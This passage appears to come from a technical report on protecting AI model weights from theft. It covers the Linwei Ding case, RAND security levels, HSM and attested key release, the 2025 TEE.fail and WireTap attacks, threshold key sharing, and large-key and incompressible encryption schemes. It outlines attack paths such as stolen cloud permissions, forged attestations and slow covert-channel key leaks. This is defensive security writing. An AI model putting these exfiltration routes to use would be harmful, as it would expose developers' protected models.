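The case of Linwei Ding shows how much one employee can take. Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service from May 2022 to May 2023. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages. Plain text of that length would take up about 6 MB, or 0.0006% of the size of the example model's weights.

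The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a networking component. A short list of settings leaves out much of this infrastructure knowledge. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", about Google's computing platform. While Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's identification card at Google's office to make it look as if he was at work.

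The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that federal judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended during the thefts that they would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has imposed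 sanctions on his business network.

Ding copied the files over an ordinary connection, so an air gap would have stopped the uploads, but he could still have remembered how the systems worked. An engineer who spends a year on a training run learns its main settings without trying, and knows which experiments failed. A competitor that hires the engineer therefore gets some of the tacit knowledge that a leaked file lacks.

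RAND's higher security levels for insights reflect this problem. They are matched to the same classes of attacker as its levels for weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing the research into sections and letting each person see only what the job requires. At level 4, encryption separates the sections so that a planted employee can reach only one of them. Access to the most sensitive insights requires two people. Employees must report certain relationships and accept limits on travel, remote work and social media, and guards may search them as they leave.

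At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive sections, staff need a security clearance or an equivalent check, and all work takes place at approved, isolated sites, possibly with living quarters. These rules would disrupt AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed about this disruption and about the need for strong security, but not about when the protection would justify the disruption.

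An encryption key doesn't pose the same problem, because nobody needs to know it. A 256-bit key written in hexadecimal is 64 random characters, with no meaning to help anyone remember them. One machine generates the key, other machines use it, and in a well-designed system no person ever sees it. An employee who moves to a competitor therefore takes much of the training recipe with them, despite the air gap, but not the key. A dishonest administrator who could display the key might still copy it onto paper in about a minute.

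## How can key management limit the damage of a leak?

Key management can keep most keys away from a malicious program, and it can reduce how much data a single leaked key opens. It can't do much about the leak itself, because a program that has read a 256-bit key can send it through almost any channel. Each of the usual measures stops some leaks and leaves others:

| Measure | Leak it stops | Leak it doesn't stop |
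|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key stays in an HSM | Software copying the wrapping key | Theft of a data key that the HSM has released |
| Data key goes only to attested hardware | Requests from unapproved machines and programs | Leaks from the approved program, forged attestations |
| Custodians each hold part of a key | Theft from one or two of five custodians | Theft after the custodians combine their parts |
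| New key for each checkpoint and site | One leaked key opening many files | The leaked key opening its own file |
| Short key lifetime | Leaks after the owner has destroyed the key | Leaks while the key is in use |
| Ciphertext guarded like a key | Outsiders using a leaked key | Use by customers who already hold the file |
| Two independent layers of encryption | A flaw in one product exposing the weights | Leaks from a machine that holds both keys |

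### Why the data key has to leave the HSM

An HSM could in principle also keep the data key and decrypt the weights itself, but this would be too slow. An HSM that decrypts 10 MB per second would take 28 hours to decrypt the 1 TB example model, while a server processor that decrypts 5 GB per second would take 200 seconds. Amazon's cloud key service accepts at most 4 KB of data per encryption request, so a terabyte would take 244 million requests.

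The HSM therefore releases the data key to the server, which is when the system is most vulnerable. While the weights are loading, the 32-byte key that decrypts all of them is in the memory of a large, complicated machine. Erasing the key after 200 seconds doesn't help if a malicious program is already on the server, because the program can copy the key in a fraction of a second.

A faster decryption device would be a big improvement in an isolated cluster, because a malicious program on the server would have to send out a terabyte of weights instead of a 32-byte key. The server would still have access to the decrypted weights, which it needs to run the model.

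### Keys that never leave an HSM

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, April 2024 guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises owners to encrypt weights and store the encryption keys in a hardware security module (HSM). If the wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys, never leaves the HSM, no program in the cluster can read it or leak it through a covert channel. The attacker has to obtain the data keys one at a time. For a cluster with 500 encrypted files, each with its own 256-bit key, that means leaking 128,000 bits instead of the wrapping key's 256. At 10 bit/s, this takes about three and a half hours instead of 26 seconds. The attacker also has to make 500 requests to the HSM, and the owner can log every one.

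The attacker may not need the wrapping key, though. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware, points out that with a key service, decryption requires permission to use the key rather than knowledge of it. Permissions can be stolen too. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, locates the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the policy so that the service decrypts for the attacker without the key ever leaking.

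Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- In the cloud that runs the model. This is the most convenient option, but the developer has to trust the cloud company and the security of its own account there.
- On a machine that the developer controls elsewhere. A stolen cloud account is then not enough, but the developer has to build a secure key service and protect the connection to it.
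- Inside the protected hardware that runs the model, so that the key never leaves it. By the paper's reading of RAND's 2024 report, models that need SL4 or SL5 security require this option. It is hard to build, since some of these protected environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key on shutdown.

The paper also suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. If loading takes five minutes a week, an attacker with stolen permissions can reach the service only 0.05% of the time. This does not stop a malicious program on the loading machine, because the program can wait for the key to arrive.

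### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

Attested release controls who may receive the data key. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights load inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area that confidential computing provides. The TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key service checks the attestation and encrypts the data key with that public key. Only the TEE can decrypt the reply, so someone who intercepts it or administers the machine can't get the data key from it.

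An attacker using a covert channel therefore has to get code into the approved program, which is much harder than running a program elsewhere on the server.

There are several ways to do that or to get around the check:

- The approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping it small, because every extra software library adds possible flaws.
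- Someone tampers with the system that builds the program. The hostile version then gets official approval, and its attestation is perfectly genuine.
- The owner retires a faulty version but forgets to withdraw its access to the key. The attacker starts the old version, takes it over and asks for the key.
- The key service also releases keys to a program running in debugging mode, which exposes the program's memory.

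An owner can reduce all four risks by working carefully. A forged attestation is harder to deal with, because it can defeat the check even if the owner has made no mistakes.

### What the 2025 hardware attacks recovered

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that produce attestations. Two of them, WireTap (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*) and TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*), came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The third, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. All three targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects a single program. TEE.fail also broke TDX, Intel's protection for a whole virtual machine, and both TEE.fail and Battering RAM worked against SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX.

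| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers obtained | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | An SGX attestation key, within 45 minutes | Inside of the server, second-hand electronics |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Power to read and change SGX-protected memory | Motherboard, a device costing under €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine | Inside of the server and control of its operating system, under $1,000 |

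TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer memory type, so it reached server processors that the other two attacks didn't. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. The attacker must control the operating system, which is an obstacle for an intruder but not for the server's owner.

The attestation keys are the most serious loss. Chuang and colleagues extracted these keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign attestations for any software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running programs unprotected, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own.

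The vendors largely declined to take responsibility for this problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also announces no fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

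Part of the cause is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change this on existing processors.

AMD has released fixes for other attacks. In December 2025 it issued updates for one that also required physical access, although it considered that attack out of scope too (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). In April 2026 it published guidance on a flaw, reported by ETH Zurich, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations. According to Tom's Hardware, patches cover three generations of AMD's server processors.

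An attack that requires physical access can still threaten a guarded cluster, because the attacker can use any genuine processor that the key service trusts, including one in a server they bought. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only particular processors that the owner knows to be in a secure place. This is fairly easy for a developer with its own buildings, since it has a record of every machine.

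The same list is little help when the model runs on a customer's premises, because it has to include the customer's processors, and the customer already has the ciphertext and plenty of time to open the servers. Until the hardware changes, a developer should probably assume that a determined customer could extract the weights. This is an inference, since none of the published tests attacked a service that releases keys for model weights, but it is a strong one because such a service depends on the attestations that the researchers forged. RAND's 2024 report recommends physical protection in TEEs at SL4 and SL5, and the makers of these processors say their products don't provide it against such attacks.

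### Moving decryption into the accelerator

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that the non-profit SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, calls for AI accelerators that receive the weights in encrypted form and decrypt them internally instead of on the host server. Each accelerator would store its keys in a secure element, a small protected component that the server can't read. A malicious program on the server would handle only ciphertext.

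Several other controls support this one:

- The accelerator proves its identity and its software by attestation before anyone sends it sensitive data.
- It blocks the server from the parts of its memory that contain sensitive data, even if the attacker has full control of the server.
- It runs only signed code.
- It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
- It detects tampering and may respond by erasing its secrets.

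These controls would stop a leak of the data key from the host, where most malicious software would be. They would also weaken attacks like TEE.fail, because the key would no longer pass through the server's memory. They wouldn't stop a leak that starts inside the accelerator. The draft warns that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass all the other protections. It also describes composition attacks, in which a compromised host arranges permitted operations in an order that leaks confidential data.

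Not all of these features are commercially available yet. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial products don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The task force advises AI companies to negotiate with chip makers during chip design, since such features take years to develop. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, already removes the owner's need to trust the main processor.

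### Splitting a key among custodians

Threshold sharing divides a key so that a fixed number of people must cooperate to use it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five custodians each get one share. Any three can rebuild the key, but two who combine their shares learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

A small example shows how it works. Let the secret be 5. The owner picks two random numbers, here 1 and 3, and calculates a share for each custodian x from 1 to 5:

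share(x) = 5 + 1x + 3x², keeping only the remainder after division by 17

The five shares are 9, 2, 1, 6 and 0. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with a fixed formula:

secret = 3 × share(1) − 3 × share(2) + share(3) = 27 − 6 + 1 = 22

Dividing 22 by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret. Every other group of three has a similar formula. If custodian 3 is missing, the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different secret, so the first two shares don't narrow down the secret at all. For a real key, the owner replaces 17 with a prime number larger than 2^256, and each share is about as long as the key.

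The scheme protects the key because an attacker has to steal shares from several people. The extra length adds little protection, since three shares total 768 bits and take 77 seconds to leak at 10 bit/s. If each custodian independently has a 1% chance per year of losing a share to the attacker, the chance that the attacker gets at least three in a year is about 1 in 100,000. This calculation no longer applies if all five keep their shares on the same model of laptop, because one software flaw could expose them together. The owner can also lose two shares and still recover the key.

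An attacker might collect shares of a key slowly, two this year and one the next. The owner can guard against this by issuing a new set of shares for the same key and destroying the old ones, because old and new shares can't be combined to recover the key.

Threshold sharing doesn't protect a data key after three custodians have rebuilt it, because the whole key is then on one machine, where a malicious program can send it out. The method is also too slow for daily use. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 stopped about every three hours, and calling three custodians together for each restart would be impractical. Threshold sharing suits keys that an owner rarely needs, such as the wrapping key for an off-site backup. It suits root signing keys even better, because with some methods the custodians' devices can each calculate part of a signature without ever assembling the key.

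The SL5 draft requires two authorized people for certain privileged operations, especially those that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. It allows the owner to enforce this either by splitting the key or by using an approval workflow. The workflow is weaker because the complete key still exists in one device, and an attacker who defeats the device's software doesn't need anyone's approval.

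### A new key for each checkpoint and site

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a program saves during training so that the run can continue after a fault. A run that saves one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints. If they all share a data key, a leak of that key exposes every checkpoint, including those saved after the leak. Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key limits the exposure from one leaked key to one checkpoint.

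How much separate keys limit the damage depends on which checkpoint's key leaks. A checkpoint from the first week is of little use to a thief. The last one is the finished model, and a thief who has its key doesn't need the other 2,159. Separate keys are more useful for disposal. Once an owner destroys every copy of an old checkpoint's key, nobody can decrypt that checkpoint from the drives that still contain it.

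Separate keys for each site prevent a combination of two partial thefts. Suppose ten sites hold the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing the ciphertext and a separate 1% chance of leaking the key:

| Arrangement | What the thief needs | Chance per year |
|---|---|---:|
| One key for all ten sites | Ciphertext from any site and the key from any site | 0.9% |
| A different key for each site | Ciphertext and key from the same site | 0.1% |

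The numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of separate keys. A thief who breaks into one site may well get both the file and its key there, in which case separate keys don't help. They do help when the thief gets the file from one site and a key from another, for example through a careless backup and a weak server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, partly because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, and weights are unusually large. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single operation, so a program has to divide a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces, although it may use the same key for all of them.

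### Short key lifetimes

The US standards agency NIST calls the time during which an owner may use a key its cryptoperiod. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), the latest version of NIST's general guidance, is a draft that was open for comment until February 2026 and would replace the May 2020 edition. It recommends cryptoperiods by type of key and treats the consequences of a leak as one of the factors that determine them. The draft adds a section on storing keys. It also covers archiving, destroying and keeping an inventory of keys, all of which an owner needs to do to be sure that an old key is gone. The guidance is for US government agencies, and private companies can follow it voluntarily.

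Changing keys often does almost nothing to stop a leak. Even if the owner changes a 256-bit key every day, a channel that carries only 0.003 bit/s can leak the whole key before the next change. The owner also cannot cancel a decryption key that has leaked.

Destroying a key limits the damage if the owner does it before the attacker has the key. This is most practical when weights are moved between sites. The sender encrypts the weights with a new key used only for that transfer. The receiver decrypts them on arrival, re-encrypts them with a local key and confirms that they are complete. Both then destroy the transfer key. If somebody copied the drive on the way, that copy is now useless, even if other secrets leak later.

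Changing keys often is harder for stored weights. Re-encrypting a terabyte takes only minutes of computing time, but the owner has to replace every copy at every site. Very short key lifetimes also increase the risk that the owner destroys a key too early and loses the model.

### Guarding the ciphertext as closely as the key

People usually encrypt files so they can worry less about where the files are stored. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, which has weaker protection than the TEE. But they also list theft of the encrypted weights as a risk, because of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks.

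In an isolated cluster, there is a good argument for guarding the ciphertext as well as the key. A bandwidth limit can protect the ciphertext but not the key, and an owner who keeps the ciphertext inside doesn't have to find or block every slow channel that could leak the key.

The owner can also reduce the number of copies outside. In the earlier example of ten sites, going from ten copies to two lowers the yearly chance of a theft from about 10% to 2%. This measure does not work at customers' sites. The owner should handle the remaining copies by the same rules as keys: record who has each one, have two people present when it moves, and destroy the drive at the end.

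RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a 2026 list of security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, calls for encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption and storing the weights on secure servers instead of local devices. RAND's fuller version adds isolated storage and backups in secure locations. Its controls for weights at the deployment stage don't include splitting keys or limiting their lifetimes, so an owner who followed only that list would still have to make most decisions about keys.

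### Two independent layers of encryption

An owner can encrypt the weights twice, with different keys and different products, so that a mistake in one product, such as Debian's random-number fault, doesn't expose them by itself. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If half the failures of one layer also affect the other, that chance is 0.5%, so the second layer only halves the risk. The second key does little to slow a leak, because the two keys total 512 bits and leak in 51 seconds at 10 bit/s.

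Whether two layers of encryption protect data independently depends on where their keys end up. If one server removes both layers, it has both keys in memory, where a single malicious program can take them. It is better for a storage system to remove the outer layer and the accelerator to remove the inner one, because an attacker who controls the server between them then gets neither key.

The SL5 draft requires traffic between protected sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each validated under the US government standard FIPS 140-3 at Level 3 or higher. The task force lists as an open question whether even several such devices can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. The requirement covers only data in transit, so it doesn't protect stored weights, and it can't stop a program that reads the key or the weights before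 they reach the link.

### A thousand keys instead of one

All these measures leave the leaked secret small. An owner can make it larger by dividing the weights into many pieces, called shards, and encrypting each with its own random key. If the 1 TB example model has 1,000 shards of 1 GB, the keys come to 256,000 bits, or 32 KB:

| Arrangement | Bits the attacker must leak | At 1 bit/s | At 10 bit/s |
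|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1,000 independent shard keys | 256,000 | 3 days | 7.1 hours |
| 1,000 shard keys under one root key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 26 seconds |

Seven hours is still short, but the owner is more likely to notice the channel in that time than in 26 seconds. Under the poor conditions assumed here, where overhead triples the data sent and the channel is used only 1% of the time, the transfer at 10 bit/s would take 89 days. An attacker who is interrupted halfway has the keys to half the weights, which is probably not enough for a working model.

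Sharding can also spread the keys over many machines. A large model usually runs on several accelerators, and each needs only some of the weights. If each machine receives only the keys to its own shards, a malicious program on one machine can't collect the full set, however long it waits. This may be a bigger benefit than the longer transfer time, but it requires a key service that never sends all the keys to the same machine.

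The last row of the table shows how easily an owner can lose the benefit of separate keys. Tracking 1,000 unrelated keys is inconvenient, so a designer will be tempted to calculate them all from one root key, or to wrap them with one wrapping key and store them beside the shards. Either way, a thief with the ciphertext needs only the root or wrapping key, not all 256,000 bits. An HSM can protect that key well, but if it leaks, the separate shard keys add no protection.

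TEE.fail demonstrated this problem on a working system. Secret, a blockchain network that runs programs on confidential data, relied on a single master key that all its validating computers shared. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network.

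## Can a key be made too large to leak?

An owner can make a key so large that leaking it through a slow channel would take months or years. The size helps only if no shorter value can be used in place of the key, because a program inside the cluster could calculate that value from the key and send it instead.

Adi Shamir, who invented the method of splitting keys among custodians, suggested making secrets too large to leak at a security conference in February 2013. Leyden (2013) reports in *Prepare for 'post-crypto world', warns godfather of encryption* that Shamir wanted defenders to assume that undetected malware was already inside their most isolated computers. He expected that such malware could not get much data out. Coca-Cola's secret formula should therefore not be kept in a 1 KB file, he said: "I want that file to be 1TB, which can not be exfiltrated."

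Ron Rivest, who developed the RSA method with Shamir, asked what would stop the malware from compressing the file. Probably nothing would if the file held a formula. A 1 KB text padded to a terabyte still contains 1 KB of information, and a program that can find the text can send it without the padding. The same applies to a 10 KB training recipe. A key, however, has no meaning and can have any length, so its owner can fill a terabyte with random bits that no method can compress.

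### The bounded retrieval model

Cryptographers had been studying large keys for several years by then. Their bounded retrieval model lets the attacker run any program on a machine that holds a secret key of k bits. The program can read the whole key and calculate anything from it, but it can send out no more than ℓ bits, where ℓ is smaller than k. An encryption method is secure in this model if those ℓ bits don't help the attacker, however the program computes them.

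*Intrusion-Resilience Via the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski, 2006) gives the example of a 5 GB key and malware that can send out 0.5 GB. The name "bounded retrieval model" comes from *Perfectly Secure Password Protocols in the Bounded Retrieval Model* (Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish, 2006), which covers a narrower case. There, an intruder can copy a limited number of entries from a server's password file but can't send a calculated summary of the rest. The goal is a file so large that an intruder can't take it away and test millions of likely passwords against it elsewhere.

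Di Crescenzo and colleagues expected the limit to hold because storage is cheaper than bandwidth and large transfers are easy to notice. Both reasons are weak for a server with a fast internet connection. A 5 GB key takes 40 seconds to copy over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The model fits an air-gapped cluster much better because the known covert channels are slow.

A large key doesn't help if the software reduces it to a short one before using it. Suppose a program reduces a terabyte of random bits to 256 bits with SHA-256, a standard hash function (a formula that turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string), and encrypts the weights with the result. *Defending Against Key Exfiltration* (Bellare and Dai, 2017) points out that malware can do the same calculation and send out the 256 bits. The software also can't read a terabyte every time it encrypts something. A useful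 method therefore has to read only a small part of the key, and the attacker must not know in advance which part.

### Random probes into a huge key

In 2016 Mihir Bellare and two colleagues published an encryption scheme that does this, which Bellare and Dai call BKR. To encrypt a message, the program:

1. picks a short random number, the selector;
2. uses a hash function to turn the selector into a list of random positions in the big key;
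3. reads the bits at those positions, which form the subkey;
4. hashes the selector and the subkey together to get a short key of ordinary length;
5. encrypts the message with the short key and stores the selector next to the ciphertext.

Anyone who has the big key can repeat steps 2 to 4 and decrypt the message. An attacker who leaked part of the big key before step 1 didn't know which positions the selector would pick, so the leaked part almost certainly lacks some of the necessary bits.

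The security of the scheme depends on how well such an attacker can predict the subkey. If the program reads p bits and the attacker has leaked a fraction λ of the big key, the best possible chance of guessing the whole subkey is about:

chance = 2^(−p × w(λ)), with w(λ) = −log₂(1 − x)

Here x is the number between 0 and ½ for which −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) = 1 − λ. If a tenth of the key has leaked, x is about 0.316 and w is about 0.55, so each probe adds about 0.55 bits of security, and 500 probes into a 1 TB key leave the attacker a chance of about 2^−274. The scheme needs 468 probes to limit the chance to 2^−256, whereas an earlier bound would have required 24,954. If half the key has leaked, w falls to 0.168, and the attacker's chance at 500 probes rises to 2^−84.

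The formula is complicated because the attacker's best strategy is to summarise the whole key with an error-correcting code, rather than copy some of its bits. If the attacker can leak a tenth as many bits as the key contains, the summary lets them get 68% of probed bits right, compared with 55% if they copy a tenth of the key and guess the rest.

A 7-bit key shows how this is possible. An attacker who leaks four of the bits and guesses the other three has an 11/14 chance, or 79%, of predicting a randomly chosen bit correctly. The Hamming code improves on this with a set of 16 seven-bit patterns, chosen so that every possible key is within one bit of exactly one pattern. The malware can use the four bits to identify the pattern nearest the key. An attacker who takes that pattern as a guess at the key has a 7/8 chance, or 88%, of getting a random bit right.

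BKR reads one bit per probe, which wastes effort because a disk delivers a whole block of data at a time. Bellare and Dai worked out how many probes are enough if the program uses the entire block. Their figures are for a 100 GB key of which 10 GB has leaked, and they limit the attacker's chance to 2^−128:

| Data used per probe | Probes needed |
|---|---:|
| 1 bit | 271 |
| 1 byte | 61 |
| 8 bytes | 45 |
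| 512 bytes | 43 |
| 4,096 bytes | 43 |

With 512-byte blocks, the program makes about a sixth as many reads as with single bits. Larger blocks bring almost no further gain. An attacker who has leaked a tenth of the blocks knows the whole subkey if every probe lands among them, and it takes 39 probes to push that chance below 2^−128. Using whole blocks makes the subkey longer, about 22 KB instead of 271 bits, so it takes more time to hash. Bellare and Dai say that the faster reading saves more time than the extra hashing takes.

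### Why a finished file is harder to protect

These results assume that the leak happens before the program picks the selector. That assumption suits logins, where a server can send a new random challenge each time and the answer to an old challenge is useless. Bellare and Dai also improved a login scheme in which the user carries a big key on a USB stick. Their preliminary version took a few seconds per login.

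The selector for a finished model's encrypted weights is already stored next to the ciphertext. Malware with access to the big key can read the selector, make the same probes and calculate the short key. It then sends only 256 bits, which takes 0.26 seconds at 1,000 bit/s, even if the big key is a terabyte.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, which don't cover existing files when malware can still read the key. Dziembowski concedes a similar limit. His method creates a short key for each communication session, but malware present during a session can steal that session's key, so only sessions without malware on either machine are safe. At the 2013 conference, Shamir also said that cryptography is hard to use effectively when malware can watch the decryption.

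Signing keys have the same weakness. A program that can use a large signing key can sign one hostile software update and leak the signature instead of the key. For an elliptic-curve key, the signature is typically 512 bits long. The key's size would only stop the attacker from signing other updates later.

The big key does protect future files. If malware leaks a tenth of it and then disappears, a checkpoint the owner encrypts the following month is still safe. But replacing a short key every month is simpler and gives much the same protection.

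### A separate subkey for every block

An owner can remove the shortcut by dividing the weights into small blocks and giving each block its own selector and short key. The software must not keep any short master key from which it could calculate the others. To open the whole model, the attacker then has to leak either all the short keys or the big key, whichever is smaller:

bits to leak ≈ the smaller of (size of the big key) and (number of blocks × 256)

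For the 1 TB example model, blocks of 4 KB give 250 million short keys with a total size of 8 GB. A 1 GB big key is smaller than that, so the attacker would send the big key, which has 8 × 10^9 bits. The table works this out for several arrangements:

| Big key | Block size | All short keys together | Bits to leak | At 1,000 bit/s | At 10 bit/s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 GB | Whole file | 32 bytes | 256 | 0.26 s | 26 s |
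| 1 GB | 1 MB | 32 MB | 256 million | 3 days | 296 days |
| 1 GB | 4 KB | 8 GB | 8 billion | 93 days | 25 years |
| 100 GB | 4 KB | 8 GB | 64 billion | 2 years | 203 years |

These times assume a perfect channel that runs without interruption. With threefold overhead and a channel that works 1% of the time, the 93 days become 76 years. The last row shows that enlarging the big key eventually stops helping, because the attacker switches to sending the short keys. Smaller blocks would raise that limit, but at 32 bytes per block the short keys would together be as large as the weights.

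The published proofs don't cover this design, because the malware has access to all the selectors before it selects what to send. The calculation assumes that the malware can't send a summary more useful than the keys themselves. This assumption seems likely to hold for well-chosen hash functions, but an owner should want a proof before relying on it.

An attacker who runs out of time gets little. Half of the 1 GB key opens practically no blocks, because all 43 probes for a block must land in the leaked half. Leaking 90% of the key takes 83 days at 1,000 bit/s and opens only about 1% of the blocks. Sending short keys instead gives steadier progress, but half a gigabyte of them opens just 6% of the model.

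The obvious alternative to probing a big key is to store 250 million independent random keys, one per block. This is ordinary sharding with much smaller shards, and it needs only standard encryption. The list of keys takes up 8 GB, so leaking all of it would take two years at 1,000 bit/s. The big key takes up less space, and the same key can protect later models too. But saving 7 GB is a poor reason to choose the less familiar method in a cluster that already stores terabytes of weights.

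Both methods also make side-channel attacks harder, because each short key decrypts only 250 AES blocks when the weights load, compared with 62 billion for a single data key.

### Speed, storage and backup

Decryption with a big key is slower, mainly because it requires extra reads. With 45 probes of 8 bytes per block, loading the example model takes about 11 billion reads. If the key is in main memory and each read takes 100 nanoseconds, one processor core needs 19 minutes and 32 cores need about 35 seconds, plus the time for hashing. A solid-state drive that handles a million reads per second would need three hours. A 1 GB key is therefore practical if it fits in memory, but a terabyte key on a drive would cause long delays whenever the model restarts.

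Creating the key takes time as well. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022), a paper on a related method, describes a slow set-up as unavoidable because the system has to generate the whole key, although later operations read only small parts of it. The source of the random bits also matters, because computers commonly produce long random strings by stretching a short seed. If malware captures a 32-byte seed while the owner is creating the key, the attacker can use it to rebuild the entire gigabyte key.

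A gigabyte of storage costs almost nothing, but a terabyte at every site is a more noticeable expense. *Incompressible Encodings*, by Moran and Wichs, shows how to avoid wasting that space by storing useful data, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a film collection, in a scrambled form that also serves as the secret key. Anyone with the scrambled copy can recover the data. An attacker who already has the original data still has to steal nearly the whole scrambled copy, because many different scrambled copies are possible and the data doesn't reveal which one the owner made. An AI developer could in principle use part of its training text this way.

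Backup is the hardest part. An owner who loses the big key loses the model, so at least one copy must be kept elsewhere. If the owner encrypts that copy with an ordinary 256-bit key, an attacker who has stolen the backup needs only those 256 bits to recover the big key. The owner could instead store the backup unencrypted in a guarded vault, but its secrecy would then depend on the guards.

Every site that runs the model has the same problem, because each needs its own copy of the big key. At a site with a 1 gigabit per second connection, malware could send out a 1 GB key in 8 seconds. The method therefore suits a model that stays in isolated clusters. If customers use the model over the internet, the owner would also have to restrict outgoing data at each site that serves them.

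### Making the ciphertext large instead

Incompressible encryption keeps the key short and makes it useless to anyone who hasn't stored almost the entire ciphertext. Guan, Wichs and Zhandry, in *Incompressible Cryptography*, define it by a test:

1. The attacker sees the complete ciphertext and can calculate anything from it.
2. The attacker has to discard everything except a summary that is somewhat shorter than the ciphertext.
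3. The attacker then receives the secret key.

The encryption passes if the attacker still learns nothing about the message. Ordinary encryption fails because someone who kept the first 1% of an encrypted file can usually decrypt that 1% once the key leaks. In the basic version by Guan and colleagues, the ciphertext includes a very long random string, and decryption requires a value calculated from all of it. An attacker missing a substantial part of the string can't calculate that value.

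*On Forward-Secure Storage* (Dziembowski, 2006) proposed an earlier form of this approach for files on a computer that malware might infect. In the paper's example, malware sends out 1 GB of a 5 GB ciphertext, and the key leaks later. The contents stay secret, but only if the attacker didn't have the key while the malware still had access to the file.

Incompressible encryption could help a model's owner in one situation, when an alarm interrupts the theft of the ciphertext. A thief who has 80% of the file and later gets the key can read 80% of the weights if the encryption is ordinary, but nothing if it is incompressible. The gain may be small, since 80% of the weights is probably not a working model anyway.

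It doesn't help against an attacker who has the whole file, such as a customer or someone who stole a backup drive. An owner could try to make the file too large to keep, but even 100 TB fits on a few hard drives. The owner would also have to store that much at every site and read all of it each time the model loads.

The method makes more sense against mass surveillance. Guan, Wichs and Zhandry (2023), in *Multi Instance Randomness*, consider a state that records encrypted data from everyone on the internet but has room for only 1% of it. They want to guarantee that the state can learn something about only roughly 1% of the messages, even if it later gets every key. A state that wants one company's model does not face this storage limit.

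Long messages are a further difficulty because, in the basic version, the ciphertext is many times the size of the message. Guan and colleagues also describe a version that adds almost no length, but its secret key is at least as long as the message, so a terabyte of weights would need a key of at least a terabyte. That version also relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very powerful but still impractical tool for hiding how a program works. *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions* (Branco, Döttling and Dujmovic, 2022) achieves a similarly compact ciphertext without such a strong assumption.

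### From theory to use

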